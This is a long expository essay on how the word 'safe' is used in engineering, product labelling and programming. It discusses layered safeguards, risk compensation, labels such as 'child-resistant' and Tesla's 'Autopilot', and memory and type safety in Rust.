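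Dulac and colleagues accept much of Perrow's case against redundancy but think he was too pessimistic because he considered no other way to make systems safer. Engineers can also replace a dangerous chemical with a harmless one, or simplify a design so that its parts affect one another less. Dulac and colleagues consider redundancy and protection systems among the least effective and most expensive approaches.

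Other researchers answered Perrow by pointing to organisations, such as air traffic control, that use redundancy extensively and run dangerous operations with very few accidents. Dulac and colleagues don't find this convincing. Controllers keep aircraft far apart and divide the sky into separate sectors, so a mistake in one place rarely spreads before someone can correct it. Perrow would have expected such a system to be fairly safe.

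His examples show that a safeguard can cause an accident. But showing that safeguards do more harm than good would require comparing these accidents with the ones safeguards prevented, which are much harder to count. The Fermi case is a good reason to analyse added parts for new hazards, but not to leave out safeguards such as lifeboats.

### Bhopal, and an accident in which nothing broke

Leveson objects to the Swiss cheese model itself. She considers it a version of the older idea that accidents are chains of failures, each leading to the next. She also says it treats the slices as independent, an assumption she calls "almost always untrue in real systems".

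Her main example is the 1984 disaster at a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, where toxic gas escaped and killed thousands of people. The plant had a refrigeration unit to keep the chemical from reacting, a scrubber to neutralise escaping gas, a flare tower to burn what the scrubber missed, and a water curtain to catch the rest. Multiplying the failure rates of these devices would have made a disaster look practically impossible.

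But demand for the chemical had dropped, and the company was cutting costs. It had turned off the refrigeration and halved the maintenance and operating staff. Neither the scrubber nor the flare tower was operating on the night of the accident, for lack of maintenance. An audit two years earlier had noted the plant's deficiencies, but the company never corrected them.

Larouzee and Le Coze defend Reason, arguing that his model covers the whole system, including senior managers, and that Leveson misreads it when she says that its final event is an operator's unsafe act. The final event in the model is the accident. In 1990, Reason had listed Bhopal among the disasters that showed the importance of latent failures, and he traced such failures mainly to top-level decisions.

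This is a fair defence of the model, which can accommodate a budget cut that opens holes in every slice. But the product rule doesn't hold in that case, and Leveson is right that multiplying the failure rates at Bhopal would have given a meaningless number. In beta-factor terms, cost cutting had pushed the fraction of failures that were shared close to one.

Leveson also objects that some accidents happen even though every component works as specified, which is harder to answer. A computer at a chemical plant in England controlled the flow of catalyst and cooling water into a reactor. As instructed, its programmers had made it leave all the controls as they were and sound an alarm if any fault occurred. One day, it had just added catalyst and had only begun to increase the cooling water when it received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil, so it kept the water at a low flow. The reactor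 overheated, the relief valve opened, and the contents escaped into the air.

Even the relief valve did what it was supposed to do. The instruction to the programmers could count as a hole in the Swiss cheese model, since Reason includes design deficiencies among latent conditions. But engineers would not have found it by testing the layers one at a time, because each would have passed. They would have had to ask how the parts might interact. According to Leveson, if they had foreseen the problem, they would have made the computer open the water valve before the catalyst valve. That would have cost much less than adding another layer.

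### When is a fallible layer good enough?

Under the stricter limit of one injury in a million years, the boiler's protective layers must not all fail together more than one time in 1,000. If the owner assumes that two identical valves fail independently, they seem to meet this limit easily, because both would fail only one time in 10,000. But if a tenth of their failures are shared, both fail about one time in 925, which is too often. More valves of the same kind won't solve the problem, because the shared failures alone occur one time in 1,000.

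Suppose the owner replaces one valve with a switch that cuts off the fire. The switch also fails one time in 100, but it has so little in common with the remaining valve that they share only 1 per cent of failures. Both layers then fail together about one time in 5,000. The owner might also allow a 2 per cent chance that he has overlooked a strong connection between them, in which case both would fail one time in 100. The formula for flawed arguments then gives a figure of about one in 2,500, which is still acceptable, even though each device on its own still fails one time in 100.

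These numbers hold only if someone tests both devices often enough to find a hidden fault, and if the switch doesn't create a hazard of its own. The owner also has to keep paying for maintenance, which the company at Bhopal did not do.

Saying "it is only one layer" doesn't fully defend a device that fails. The person defending it should also be able to name the other layers and explain why they would still work when this one doesn't. Google could do this for the memory error in its Android image decoder, because Scudo, the phone's memory manager, doesn't rely on the compiler having caught the mistake.

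## Do safety labels mislead the people who rely on them?

The owner of a steam boiler can find out how often its valve sticks and whether the switch has the same weakness. Someone who buys pills or a car usually has only the name and some small print. Critics of safety labels worry that such buyers read the label as a promise the makers never intended, and that they then take risks they would otherwise avoid. These worries are separate, because a person can misread a label without changing what she does, and she can take more risks because of a device she understands.

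### What people take the words to mean

Few researchers seem to have compared how people read "safe", "proof" and "resistant", so the nearest evidence concerns words that describe the risk of side effects. European drug regulators call a side effect "common" if it affects between 1 and 10 per cent of patients, and "rare" if it affects between 0.01 and 0.1 per cent. In 2004 Peter Knapp and colleagues tested these words on 120 people who took cholesterol-lowering drugs. People who read that constipation was "common" estimated their own chance of it at 34 per cent on average, while those who read the actual figure, 2.5 per cent, estimated it at 8 per cent. For inflammation of the pancreas, the average estimate was 18 per cent among people who read that it was "rare" and 2 per cent among those who read the actual figure, 0.04 per cent.

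These patients understood the danger to be greater than the regulators meant, whereas critics of "safe" fear that people will understand it to be smaller. But the experiment suggests that a committee can't change how outsiders read an ordinary word just by defining it.

In a survey published in 2019, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety asked roughly 2,000 American drivers about five systems that steer a car and control its speed but need the driver's constant attention. It told the drivers only the systems' names, not the manufacturers. Of those asked about "Autopilot", 48 per cent thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel. For names such as "Traffic Jam Assist" and "ProPilot Assist", the figure was 33 per cent or less.

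Many of these drivers had probably heard of Tesla's Autopilot, so its reputation may explain part of the difference. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety avoided this problem in 2020 by inventing two names for one system, "AutonoDrive" and "DriveAssist". People who thought they were using AutonoDrive trusted the car more. But they had also received a more flattering description of the system, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the name from that of the description.

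### Do protected people take more risks?

In the late 1960s the US government made several safety features compulsory in new cars. Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* lists seat belts, steering columns that absorb energy, windscreens that resist penetration, dual brakes and padded instrument panels. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that these rules had saved no lives overall, because better-protected drivers drove more recklessly, a response researchers call risk compensation.

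Peltzman estimated what the death rate would have been without the rules and compared it with the actual rate. According to Robertson's *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (1977), Peltzman concluded that deaths had shifted from people in cars to people outside them, such as pedestrians. The result he stated most confidently was that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate" (quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Regulation*, 2023). In his December 1975 monograph, *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, he was more cautious about the cause and called the evidence "broadly consistent with some increase in driver risk-taking".

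By the official estimate for cars, a belted driver would have to crash about 1.8 times as often as she would without a belt to cancel its benefit to her. The belt doesn't protect pedestrians, though, so any extra crashes only add to their risk.

Other economists got different results. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some risk compensation, but the direct effects of the safety devices appeared to "swamp" it. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or no risk compensation. Peltzman has since called his study "a primitive piece of work" in a Chicago Booth Review interview, *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*. He adds that his critics accept the basic theory and dispute only the size of the effect.

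A better test came from belt laws, which American states adopted at different times. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, used data from all 50 states and the District of Columbia for 1983 to 1997. They looked at people in cars separately from pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. Belts can affect people outside cars only by changing how drivers behave, so if belts make drivers careless, more pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists should die as belt use rises.

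Cohen and Einav estimated the effect of belts on deaths from the changes in belt use that the laws produced. Simply comparing belt use with deaths would give the wrong answer, because people are more likely to buckle up where driving is dangerous, and that alone could make belts look harmful. Belt use rose by about 22 percentage points where the police could stop a driver just for not wearing a belt, and by about 11 points where they could fine only drivers they had stopped for something else.

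They found that belts significantly reduced deaths among people in cars and had no statistically significant effect on deaths among people outside them. This doesn't prove that drivers' behaviour stayed the same. About 5,000 people outside cars died each year, compared with 35,000 inside, and a small increase in deaths outside cars would be hard to detect. An increase large enough to cancel the lives saved would be easy to notice, because if belts reduced deaths in cars by 5 per cent, or 1,750 a year, deaths outside cars would have to rise by 35 per cent to offset it.

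Cohen and Einav also estimated that raising belt use from 68 to 90 per cent would save 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, well below the government's estimate of 5,536. Some of the gap may be due to who responds to a belt law. They cite research showing that more cautious people are more likely to comply, and such drivers gain less from a belt because they crash less often.

*Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) reproduced the main results and added 22 more years of data. Laws that let the police stop unbelted drivers were associated with 5 to 9 per cent fewer deaths in cars, and most of the estimates again showed no effect on people outside them. But with populous states weighted more heavily, three of four estimates linked a switch to the stricter kind of law with more deaths outside cars. Some risk compensation therefore remains possible, but Peltzman's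 original claim that it wipes out the benefit looks wrong for seat belts.

Safer cars may lead some drivers to take more risks. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* reports that Formula One drivers became more reckless as their cars became safer, and that safety changes between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties about the same on average. Racing drivers are paid to go fast, so they have more reason than most people to respond to extra protection by driving faster.

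None of these studies tested the effect of a name. A driver who knows that her belt would prevent fewer than half of deaths can still decide to drive a little faster because of it, without having been misled. A sunscreen trial separates the effect of the protection from the effect of the label. In 1997 Philippe Autier and colleagues gave 87 young French and Swiss holidaymakers sunscreen with a protection factor of either 10 or 30, without telling them which. Those with the stronger cream sunbathed for 3.1 hours a day on average, the others for 2.6 hours, and both groups burned about equally often. The number on the bottle can't have caused the difference, since nobody saw it. Presumably people stayed out until their skin began to redden, which a more modest label would not have changed.

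### The miner's safety lamp

In 1815 Humphry Davy enclosed the flame of a miner's lamp in fine wire gauze. Firedamp, the explosive gas in coal mines, could enter the lamp and burn there, but the gauze absorbed so much heat that the flame did not normally spread to the gas outside. In 1816 a newspaper correspondent in the mining town of Whitehaven wrote that the lamp offered "absolute security to the miner". Over the next 30 years, firedamp explosions killed 137 people in Whitehaven's pits.

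A parliamentary committee reported in 1835 that mine accidents had increased since the safety lamp's introduction. Scientific American's *English Mine Explosions*, a 19th-century report, calls the lamp "scientifically a safety lamp" and blames the miners' ignorance and carelessness.

A single broken or rusted wire in the gauze made the Davy lamp dangerous, and so did a moderate draught. Murray and Silvestre write in *Small-scale technologies and European coal mine safety, 1850–1900* that inventors designed the first lamps for still air. The lamps went out in the currents from mechanical ventilators, and a miner might then have to walk up to three miles to relight his, or risk relighting it where there was gas. Even so, 60 per cent of the safety lamps in British mines in 1868 were variants of Davy's.

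Mine owners also used the lamp to open seams that had been too dangerous to work. One was the Bensham seam at Wallsend, where miners could work only by Davy lamps. An explosion there killed 102 men and boys in 1835.

The historian Frank James (2015) gives a more favourable picture in *Safety Underground*. He reports that the number of miners killed per million tons of coal in north-east England had risen steeply before 1815 and fell just as steeply afterwards. Both accounts can be true. If a coalfield halves its deaths per ton but triples its output, its yearly deaths rise by half. The lamp made each ton of coal less deadly to mine, and the owners used part of that gain to mine more coal.

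This is good evidence that protection can increase exposure to a hazard. It is weaker evidence about the effect of the *name*, because owners would have wanted a lamp that let men work in gassy seams whatever it was called. The 1835 committee suspected that "a false reliance upon its merits" had caused disasters, but admitted that no one had survived to explain them. In 1852 another committee concluded that owners had neglected ventilation because they relied too much on the lamp. This neglect was perhaps the most harmful effect, since fresh air protected miners even when a lamp failed.

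Over the following decades engineers improved both. Murray and Silvestre find that between 1850 and 1900 the risk of a fatal accident fell by 50 to 75 per cent in every major European coal-mining country they studied except Prussia, and they attribute this partly to better lamps and ventilation.

### Names that admit a limit

Regulators have sometimes replaced a word that sounds absolute with a weaker one and attached a test to it, as UL did for burglary-resistant safes. Similarly, the official American term for medicine bottles that children struggle to open is "child-resistant", though many people call them "childproof". A 1970 law requires such packaging to be significantly difficult for children under five to open within a reasonable time, but explicitly allows that some of them may be able to open it.

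The test for child-resistant packaging gives children aged about three and a half to just over four five minutes to open a package. A tester then opens one in front of them, tells them they may use their teeth, and gives them another five minutes. At least 85 per cent must fail before the demonstration, and at least 80 per cent must still have failed by the end, so a package can pass even if one child in five opens it. At least 90 per cent of adults aged 50 to 70 in the test must also open the package and, if it is resealable, close it properly.

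The economist W. Kip Viscusi argued in 1984 that child-resistant caps had lulled parents into carelessness. Part of his evidence was that the share of painkiller poisonings involving a bottle left open rose from 41 per cent in 1972 to 49 per cent in 1978. But if the caps worked, that share would rise even if parents behaved no differently. Suppose 41 of every 100 poisonings involved open bottles and 59 involved closed ones. If better caps then prevented 16 of the 59, open bottles would account for 41 of the remaining 84, or 49 per cent.

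Some parents probably left bottles open, though perhaps because the caps were a nuisance rather than because they trusted the name. In 1996 Gregory Rodgers, an economist at the US Consumer Product Safety Commission, estimated that child-resistant packaging had cut the rate of child deaths from prescription drugs by up to 45 per cent. The caps seem to have done much more good than harm, whatever parents believed about them.

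The US Food and Drug Administration went further for sunscreens and listed words that makers may not use. Its 2011 rule treats "waterproof", "sweatproof" and "sunblock" as false or misleading. No sunscreen blocks all the sun's rays. One with a protection factor of 30 lets through about a thirtieth of the rays that cause sunburn, even when people apply it as thickly as testers do.

Sunscreen makers may write "water resistant" only with a time, either 40 or 80 minutes. Volunteers in the test spend 20 minutes at a time in the water, with breaks to dry, until they reach the total. Testers then measure the protection that is left, and the maker must print that figure. A swimmer therefore learns from the front of the bottle roughly when to put on more sunscreen, while a parent with a child-resistant bottle doesn't learn that one child in five may open it.

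Watchmakers also use the term "water-resistant", which is the term in the international standard ISO 22810, but the number they print can mislead. A watch marked "30 m" has passed a ten-minute test, when new, at the pressure found 30 metres down, but many makers advise owners to expose it to nothing worse than splashes. Worn seals, knocks and changes of temperature are more likely problems than the pressure from a swimmer's moving arm, which people often blame. An arm moving at five metres a second adds only about as much pressure as another 1.3 metres of depth. A separate standard for divers' watches, ISO 6425, requires the maker to test every watch at 125 per cent of its rated pressure. Changing "proof" to "resistant" therefore does not prevent misunderstanding if buyers read the number beside it as a depth at which they can swim.

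### "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving"

The names of Tesla's driver-assistance systems raise the same problem, even without the word "safe", because a driver who overestimates the system may stop watching the road. Tesla has defended "Autopilot" with an argument much like the one from safety belts, pointing out that pilots still have to supervise aircraft autopilots.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses car makers and dealers, objected to Tesla's use of the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". According to the DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), from May 2021 Tesla advertised them alongside a statement that the system was designed for trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". The cars could not drive themselves then and, the DMV added, still cannot. After a hearing in July 2025, an administrative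 law judge found both names misleading and proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days.

The DMV adopted the findings in December 2025 but softened the penalty. It put the manufacturing suspension on hold permanently and gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of the name "Autopilot" before the dealer suspension would begin. In the ruling, quoted in Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30 day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026), the judge had placed Tesla's naming in a "long but unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers".

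Tesla had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". In January 2026 it stopped offering Autopilot in the United States, and in February the California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) confirmed that the company would keep its licences.

Tesla also sued to overturn the ruling. It says the DMV presented no evidence that any Californian was actually confused, and that nobody can buy or use the features without repeated warnings to supervise them constantly (heise online, *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling*).

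The 2019 survey suggests that many people who know only the name "Autopilot" think they can let go of the wheel, but it didn't cover what Tesla owners believe after reading the warnings. The beliefs of people who don't own a Tesla matter too, because advertisements can influence them before they ever see the manual. The comparison with aircraft is weak because pilots train for years and know what an autopilot can't do, while a car buyer may know the word only from films.

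Customers have had less success than the DMV so far. Their separate lawsuit mainly challenges a statement on Tesla's website that cars sold since October 2016 had all the hardware needed for full self-driving. On 16 October 2026 a federal appeals court ruled that thousands of California buyers could not sue as a group, because they couldn't show that all of them had seen the statement. The judges did not decide whether the advertising was false, and the case continues, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026). Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class* reports that the drivers have since asked the full court to reconsider. The court's reasoning might apply less easily to a product's name, since almost every buyer sees it.

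Claims Journal's *Tesla Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding to Appease Europe Regulators* (2026) reports that Tesla dropped "self-driving" from its European websites in October and began calling the system "Tesla Assisted Driving", while its American site kept "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". When Dutch regulators approved a more restricted version in April, they stated that "a vehicle with FSD Supervised is not self-driving". Unlike "Assisted", "Full Self-Driving" needs a qualifier in brackets, which tells drivers about the exception but contradicts most of what the name promises.

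### From hard hats to safety helmets

Regulators have pushed for more modest names, but trade usage sometimes goes the other way. The traditional American name, "hard hat", describes the object without mentioning safety. *Global Head Protection Standards Have Led to Buyer Confusion in America*, an article from ISEA, the trade association for makers of safety equipment, quotes a sales manager who says that "safety helmet" is becoming the term the industry recognises. ISO/IEC advise drafters to write "protective helmet" instead.

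The change began around 2015, when people who climbed for a living, especially in forestry and at utilities, started to buy European mountaineering helmets, which had chin straps and no brim to block the view upwards. Manufacturers then had the same helmets certified to the American industrial standard. Safety managers in construction came to regard them as more protective than hard hats, although they were originally designed for recreation.

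ISEA blames the resulting confusion mainly on buyers who mix American and European standards. In its example, a construction company asked for a helmet that both insulated the wearer from electricity and met the European mountaineering standard. No helmet could do both, because the mountaineering standard requires ventilation holes, which could let current through. The word "helmet" may have encouraged such mistakes, but ISEA offers no evidence that another name would have helped.

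A standard described in ASN's *Industrial protective helmets* uses the more modest adjective "protective" and states a limit. Type I helmets protect the top of the head from impacts, such as those from falling objects. Type II helmets are also meant to help in a fall from standing height or up to one metre higher. A note warns that a Type II helmet is "unlikely to prevent serious head injury or death" in an uncontrolled fall from a ladder or scaffolding. Employers whose staff work at heights should therefore treat the helmet as only one part of a safe system of work.

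## When does "safe" state a guarantee in programming?

Computer scientists often call a program "safe" when they have proved something about every run of it. A single bad run would refute such a claim, which makes this use of "safe" the strongest counterexample to the comparison with safety belts. A helmet standard, by contrast, can include a warning that a helmet may not save its wearer.

### Properties that no run may break

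Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, used "safety property" for a statement that something will not happen and "liveness property" for a statement that something must happen. He was writing about programs that run several processes at once. The processes' steps can mix in too many orders to test them all, so he wanted proofs.

In his main example, one process puts messages into a buffer with room for *b* of them, and another takes them out. The safety property is that the number of messages, *n*, always satisfies 0 ≤ *n* ≤ *b*. A simplified proof starts from an empty buffer, where the property holds. The producer adds a message only after checking that *n* < *b*, and the consumer removes one only after checking that *n* > 0. If the consumer acts between the producer's check and its addition, *n* only gets smaller, so there is still room. Likewise, if the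 producer acts between the consumer's check and its removal, *n* only gets larger, so there is still a message to remove. No step can therefore break the property, however long the program runs. The proof assumes a single producer, since two producers could both check when one place is free and then both add a message.

Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, gave an exact definition. They treat a run as an infinite sequence of states, σ, in which a program that has stopped repeats its last state for ever. A property *P* is the set of runs that have it. *P* is a safety property if, for every run σ,

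σ ∉ *P* ⇒ there is an *i* such that, for every β, σ*ᵢ*β ∉ *P*.

Here σ*ᵢ* is the first *i* states of the run and β is any way of continuing it. In words, every violation shows up after finitely many steps, and nothing later can repair it. If the buffer ever holds *b* + 1 messages, an observer can point to the step where this happened. "Every message eventually arrives" is a liveness property, because a missing message may still arrive, however long it has been missing.

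Alpern and Schneider proved that every property combines a safety property with a liveness property. For example, "every request eventually gets a correct answer" combines "no request gets a wrong answer" with "every request eventually gets an answer".

The "bad thing" in this definition need not hurt anyone. One of their examples is serving a request before an earlier one. Conversely, "an ambulance eventually comes" is a liveness property, even though it matters greatly to the injured. "An ambulance comes within ten minutes" is a safety property, because if none has come after ten minutes, the property has failed. In *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (2024), Lamport recalls borrowing both names from the theory of Petri nets, a kind of diagram for processes that run at the same time, so "safety" here did not come from accident prevention.

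### Type safety

A type is a kind of value, such as a number or text. In many languages, a type checker examines the program before it runs and rejects expressions that mix types in meaningless ways, such as 3 + "cat". Robert Harper's textbook chapter *Type Safety* states what this achieves for a small language in two theorems. The notation *e* : τ means that the expression *e* has type τ, and *e* → *e*′ means that one step of computation turns *e* into *e*′.

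- Preservation: if *e* : τ and *e* → *e*′, then *e*′ : τ.
- Progress: if *e* : τ, then either *e* is a finished value or there is an *e*′ such that *e* → *e*′.

The expression (1 + 2) + 4 is a number. One step turns it into 3 + 4, which is still a number, and another turns it into 7, which is a finished value. The expression 3 + "cat" is stuck, because it is not a value and the language has no rule for the next step. Preservation means that a program that passes the checker remains well-typed after every step, and progress means that a well-typed program is never stuck. Together, they imply that a program that passes the checker never gets stuck.

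The expression 3 ÷ 0 passes the checker because both parts are numbers, but no rule gives it a value. The designers could make the checker reject every program that might divide by zero, but it would then also reject too many good programs. Most languages instead check the divisor while the program runs and signal an error if it is zero. Harper therefore adds a third possibility to the progress theorem, that a well-typed expression may signal an error. The theorem still holds for every well-typed expression, but it is weaker because it now allows these errors.

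Ladkin raised division by zero when he asked what a "safe" language could be. He suspected that people meant a language whose programs never have run-time errors, and he doubted that a practical general-purpose language could offer this. Harper's chapter supports his doubt, but type safety doesn't require programs to be free of run-time errors. The computer scientist Robin Milner summed up type safety as "well-typed programs do not go wrong", which is true only if stopping with an error doesn't count as going wrong.

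### The parts of memory safety

Carbon's terminology page, *Safety*, describes memory safety as predictable behaviour when a program uses memory, even if the program has bugs. It divides memory safety into several parts, and the last one in the table concerns threads, which are sequences of instructions that one program runs at the same time.

| Part | What the program never does |
|---|---|
| Spatial safety | Reach outside the bounds of the piece of memory it meant to use |
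| Temporal safety | Use a piece of memory after releasing it |
| Type safety | Treat data of one type as another, such as a number as an address |
| Initialization safety | Read memory before storing anything there |
| Data-race safety | Let one thread write to memory while another uses it, without coordination |

By Carbon's definition, a memory-safe language must guarantee all of these by default except data-race safety, because Carbon's developers think the security evidence does not yet justify requiring it. Jung's Go program is a difficult case for this rule. The rule seems to allow the program's data race but forbids the result, in which a number is treated as an address.

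*The Meaning of Memory Safety* (Azevedo de Amorim, Hriţcu and Pierce, 2017) defines memory safety by what it lets a programmer conclude. It rejects a list of forbidden errors as a definition, partly because programmers disagree about what belongs on the list. Suppose a program contains a routine for decoding pictures and, elsewhere, some data about a window on the screen. If the language is memory-safe and the routine has no chain of references leading to the window data, then whatever bugs the routine contains, it cannot change that data or learn anything about it, not even that it exists.

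"The Meaning of Memory Safety" proves, for a small model language, that a program can neither affect nor learn about memory it can't reach. The proofs were checked by computer. One assumption is that memory never runs out. On a real machine it can, and a program might learn from a failed request for memory that some other part is using a lot of it. The guarantee about learning also goes beyond a safety property in Alpern and Schneider's sense, because no single run shows a violation. Detecting a leak requires comparing two runs that differ only in the hidden data.

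"Thread-safe" is a looser term. Jung uses it for programs without certain bugs that arise when threads interact, but Java programmers often mean something stronger by it than Rust programmers do. Jung describes two ways to stop data races from breaking memory safety. One is to make races harmless to memory, as the designers of Java, C# and JavaScript did, which limits how much compilers can optimize programs. The other is to prevent races, as Rust's designers did with a type checker that rules them out on most data.

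According to *Data Races and Race Conditions*, a chapter of the handbook for Rust's low-level features, a safe Rust program can still deadlock, meaning that its threads wait for one another forever. Alpern and Schneider, however, list freedom from deadlock among their examples of safety properties. Both uses of "safe" are correct in computer science, so a deadlocked program can be safe in Rust's sense and still violate a safety property in Alpern and Schneider's.

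### Why a low failure rate may not be enough

Like burglars, software attackers search for weak points. Watson, Baldwin and colleagues (2025) write in *It is time to standardize principles and practices for software memory safety* that memory errors have made up about two thirds of critical security vulnerabilities in major software for over two decades. One wrong line among millions can let an attacker take complete control.

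They distinguish "strong" memory safety, which rules out a broad set of such errors deterministically, from measures that work only with some probability. One of the latter is to place a program's data at random addresses, so that an attacker has to guess where they are. Suppose that a guess succeeds one time in 65,536 and that a server restarts with new random addresses after each wrong guess. An attacker who can try 65,536 times succeeds with a probability of

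1 − (1 − 1/65,536)⁶⁵'⁵³⁶ ≈ 63 per cent.

An automated attack might need only hours to find the addresses, or no time if another bug reveals them. Random placement is a useful layer of defence, like a safe that resists drilling for 15 minutes, but it can't rule out a whole class of attacks on its own.

### Reading past the end of a list

Imagine a hospital pump that delivers a drug at one of four flow rates. Its program keeps the rates in a list called `rates`, numbered 0 to 3. Because of a bug elsewhere, the program tries to read `rates[7]`.

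A C program normally works out where item 7 would be and reads whatever is there. With four bytes per number, the list occupies 16 bytes, and the program reads from 28 bytes after its start. It might find part of a serial number and use that as the flow rate, or it might crash. The C standard leaves the behaviour undefined, so a compiler may assume this never happens and rearrange the program accordingly. Azevedo de Amorim and colleagues point out that the outcome depends on obscure details such as how the compiler laid out the memory. If the program *wrote* to `rates[7]`, it might change the limit at which the alarm sounds.

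In Rust, the program first compares 7 with the length of the list. The list has only four items, so the program panics, meaning it reports an error and, by default, ends the thread. The check works even if several threads are changing the item number. In an example from *Data Races and Race Conditions*, the program reads the shared number once and checks that copy, so no other thread can alter the copy between the check and the use.

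The Rust program accessed no memory outside the list, so it didn't violate memory safety. But the pump may have stopped, and if the drug is keeping up the patient's blood pressure, she may die. Stopping is often better than pumping at a random rate, but that depends on the drug and on whether a nurse is near, and the definition of memory safety covers neither. The program is fail-safe, in the earlier sense, only if a stopped pump is harmless.

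A better choice is `rates.get(7)`, which returns an explicit "nothing there" instead of panicking. The programmer then has to decide what the pump should do, such as keep the last valid rate and sound an alarm.

A memory-safe program can also carry on with a wrong number. Klabnik's *Memory Safety is a Red Herring* gives the example of adding 1 to the largest signed 32-bit integer. Depending on its settings, a Rust program either panics or continues with −2,147,483,648, and both outcomes are memory-safe.

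In November 2025, a panic in a Rust program at Cloudflare, a company that relays a large share of the web's traffic, left many websites largely unreachable for about three hours. The program handled traffic and loaded a file of characteristics used to recognise automated visitors. After a database change, the file contained duplicate entries and grew beyond the software's limit of 200. Loading it produced an error, and the program was written to panic on any error at that point.

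This failure doesn't count against memory safety, because the program never accessed memory it should not have, though critics of Rust could fairly cite it as a failure of a program in a "safe" language. The program failed at liveness, since requests that should have received an answer did not. The limit was a reasonable precaution, but the program responded badly when it reached it.

### What the guarantee rests on

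Ruby has no instruction for writing to an arbitrary memory address, yet Ruby programs sometimes crash because of an invalid memory access. Klabnik explains in *Does unsafe undermine Rust's guarantees?* that the fault lies outside the Ruby code. It may be in the interpreter that runs the program or in a library written in another language. A guarantee of memory safety assumes that these parts are correct. Together with the compiler and the hardware, they form the trusted base. Klabnik accepts that every language has a trusted base, and he considers a language memory-safe when the amount of code that people have to trust is small "rather than zero".

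Rust lets programmers add to the trusted base. Inside a block marked "unsafe", they may do things that the compiler cannot check, such as dereferencing a raw pointer, and they are responsible for doing them correctly. The keyword is a little misleading because a correct unsafe block is harmless, so "unchecked" might be more accurate.

A reviewer checking `Vec`, Rust's growable list, has to read its whole module, not only the blocks marked unsafe. `Vec` stores its length (the number of items it holds) and its capacity (the number that would fit), and its unsafe code relies on the length never exceeding the capacity. Suppose someone adds an ordinary function to the module that sets the length to 1,000 when the capacity is 10. The function needs no unsafe block because it only changes a number, but afterwards a request for item 500 passes the length check and reaches memory outside the list.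 The reviewer doesn't need to read code outside the module, because that code cannot set the length directly.

The usual proof of type safety, by progress and preservation, covers only programs that pass the checker completely. Timany, Krebbers and colleagues (2024) object in *A Logical Approach to Type Soundness* that it therefore shows nothing about the many programs in "safe" languages that use unsafe features. They recommend a stronger theorem, which describes how code of each type must behave. Anyone who writes an unsafe library can then prove separately that it behaves as its type requires.

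In a project called RustBelt, Jung and three colleagues used computer-checked proofs to show that the typing rules for a realistic part of Rust are sound and that well-typed programs have no undefined behavior. They also worked out what each unsafe library has to satisfy. Their work uncovered errors in Rust's standard library, but it left out some features, including part of what happens during a panic. Most programmers will never write such a proof, but they can use Miri, a tool that runs a program and reports violations of the rules. A run with no reported violations doesn't prove that the code is correct.

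The trusted base can be large in practice. Tiffany, Agvanian and colleagues (2026), in *We Need to Talk About the Actual Guarantees of Rust-based Systems*, counted unsafe code in a web application through which students submit homework. The application and the libraries it depends on contained 33,735 unsafe regions, where the compiler relies on a programmer's judgement, and 9,982 of them were reachable from the part they examined. Most are probably correct, and many belong to libraries that thousands of other programs use and test.

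Tiffany and colleagues also show that the guarantee is narrow, even when all the unsafe code is correct. They write that Rust guarantees only that a valid program has no undefined behaviour. Researchers who build secure systems in Rust often rely on more than this. For example, the experimental operating system RedLeaf is meant to recover when one of its components crashes. Its designers assumed that a component with read-only access to data cannot change it. But Rust has standard tools, built on correct unsafe code, that allow controlled changes through read-only access.

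Using one of these tools, Tiffany and colleagues wrote a scheduler, the component that decides which task runs next. If the scheduler crashed just after taking a task off the list, RedLeaf could not restore the task, and it never ran again. The program had no memory error, so Rust's guarantee held, but RedLeaf's designers had taken that guarantee to cover more than it did.

### Bugs in Android and Linux

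Google has published the best-known figures on memory-safe languages in use. In 2022 it reported that nobody had found a memory-safety vulnerability in Android's Rust code. Klabnik notes that many of Android's C and C++ components had historically had more than one per thousand lines. By November 2025 Android contained about five million lines of Rust, and Google had found one potential vulnerability in them, the error in the image decoder that Scudo would have made harmless. At one per thousand lines, there would have been about 5,000. As Google wrote more of its new code in memory-safe languages, memory errors fell from 76 per cent of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to less than 20 per cent in 2025.

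Comparing 5,000 with one isn't a controlled experiment. The C and C++ code is older, so people have had longer to find its flaws, and Google may have assigned different programmers to the Rust code or reviewed it more carefully. These differences could plausibly explain a factor of two or even ten, but hardly a factor of several thousand.

The first Rust entry in the Linux kernel's public list of vulnerabilities, from December 2025, also came from unsafe code. The flaw was in a component that passes messages between Android programs. One thread moved the items of a list to a temporary list and released its lock, while another thread could still be removing one of the same items. The two threads could then corrupt the links between items and crash the kernel. A comment next to the unsafe operation justified it on the grounds that each item was either in the original list or in no list, but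 the programmer had overlooked the temporary list.

In both cases, the error arose where Rust's guarantee depends on a person, as the theory predicts. A memory error in fully checked code, with nothing wrong in the trusted base, would damage Rust's claim much more.

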